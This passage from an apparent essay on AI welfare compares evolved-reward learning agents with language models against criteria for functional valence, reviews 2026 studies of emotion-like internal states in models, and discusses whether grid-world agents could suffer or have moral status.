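| Criterion | Agents with an evolved reward | Language models, according to Williams |
|---|---|---|
| A passing internal state with a sign and an intensity | Yes, though zero may be arbitrary | Yes |
| Regular triggers, without anyone asking about the state | Yes | Yes |
| Motivates actions that change the world | Yes, through learning | Weak evidence |
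| Motivates actions that change the state itself | Unclear | Untested in the main studies |
| Serves as a common currency | Yes, for learning | Some evidence, mainly for choosing |
| Belongs to the one who has it | Only in a minimal sense | Some evidence against |
| Affects attention, memory and judgement | Untested | Untested |

The agents do best on learning, because the experimenters built them to learn from reward. But a reward affects a Q-learner's actions only by changing the estimates it uses to choose them, so a penalty cannot make it pull back the way pain makes a person drop a hot pan.

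Kanagawa and Doya's prey come closest to acting on the state itself, since they can end the penalty for seeing a predator by turning away. Turning away is a little like taking a painkiller, but it changes what the agent sees rather than how the agent responds to what it sees. Experimenters could separate the two by giving agents an action that reduces the penalty while leaving the predator in view.

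The reward belongs to the agent in the minimal sense that it affects only that agent's learning. The agent is not playing a role, but it also has no model of itself. It would be easy to test whether the reward affects the agent's judgement. Experimenters could teach agents to approach one cue and avoid another, give half of them a series of bad outcomes in an unrelated task, and then show all of them a cue halfway between the two. If the unlucky agents avoided it more often than the others, their reward would have something in common with a mood.

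These results support calling an evolved reward a component of functional valence, at least in animals that learn from it, but not the whole of valence.

### What Williams finds in language models

Williams examines three studies of language models published in 2026. Sofroniew and colleagues, at Anthropic, recorded the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters, each feeling one of 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the activity patterns differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. But the same patterns appeared for the emotions of the model's own character, the user and fictional people, so the patterns may be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions.

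Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier and found fairly consistent preferences. When models could end a conversation, they tended to end those they rated as less happy, though this tendency varied a lot between models. Williams points out that a model might both end a conversation and report sadness because it has judged the topic inappropriate.

The study by Han and colleagues bears most directly on how reward might produce valence. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to find one emoji in a maze and avoid another. The training used an internal dimension that also tracked whether the model was succeeding at other tasks, such as maths problems. Pushing the model towards the negative end of this dimension made it less confident and more likely to refuse requests. This had the same effects on models that had not been trained on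 the maze, so the dimension existed before the training.

Nobody has shown that a language model learns from activity on this dimension the way the simulated agents learn from reward. Williams therefore suggests letting an untrained model explore the maze without reward while experimenters push the dimension up or down after each move. If the model came to seek the right emoji, and kept seeking it after the pushes stopped, the dimension would be acting as an internal learning signal.

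Williams also proposes a painkiller test, in which a model learns by trial which of several buttons makes its internal state more positive. *The Pain Axis* (2026) cites work in which models gave themselves interventions of this kind when users were frustrating. To pass Williams's test, a model would have to respond to the change in its state, not to a description of what the intervention does. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes functional valence in language models nor rules it out.

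### Feeling and moral status

Even if an evolved reward had every functional mark of valence, it might not feel like anything. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020) separates the problem of making a robot that simulates feelings from the harder problem of making one that has them. It discusses people with pain asymbolia, who know the location and intensity of a pain but do not suffer from it. Detecting damage, even consciously, is therefore not enough for suffering. The paper concludes that any test for pain in a machine has to examine how the machine works.

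Some philosophers think suffering requires more than an unpleasant experience. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) draws on Thomas Metzinger's view that suffering also involves a loss of control, and so depends on a model of oneself as something that controls itself. On this view, an agent in a grid world could not suffer from a negative reward even if it were conscious, because it has no such model.

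The agent in the hungry-thirsty world consists of little more than four reward values, 864 estimates and a rule for updating the estimates. A person could do its calculations on paper. Some philosophers base moral status on conscious experience, and there is no good reason to think this agent has any. Those who require a richer functional role would also deny it moral status, because it fails most of Williams's thicker criteria.

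Brian Tomasik disagrees in his 2014 essay *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, arguing that even the agents of that time could have moral weight. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) cites his argument and adds that, if he is right, we need a general theory of the agents' happiness to know how to treat them.

One can defend such a view without claiming that a grid-world agent has a rich inner life. If sentience comes in degrees, a very simple learner might have a very small amount. Someone who thinks sentience is all or nothing may still be unsure which systems have it. Suppose a grid-world life has a one-in-a-billion chance of mattering as much as a vole's. The 10.8 million lives in one condition of Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment would then together matter, in expectation, about one per cent as much as one vole's life. This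 result depends on the one-in-a-billion figure, which nobody knows how to estimate.

The arbitrary zero makes the problem worse. Experimenters who wanted to treat such agents well could add a constant to every reward, large enough to remove all the penalties, without changing the best policy. If welfare depends on reward, this would turn a bad life into a good one. If welfare depends on prediction error, the agents would benefit only until their predictions adjusted to the higher rewards.
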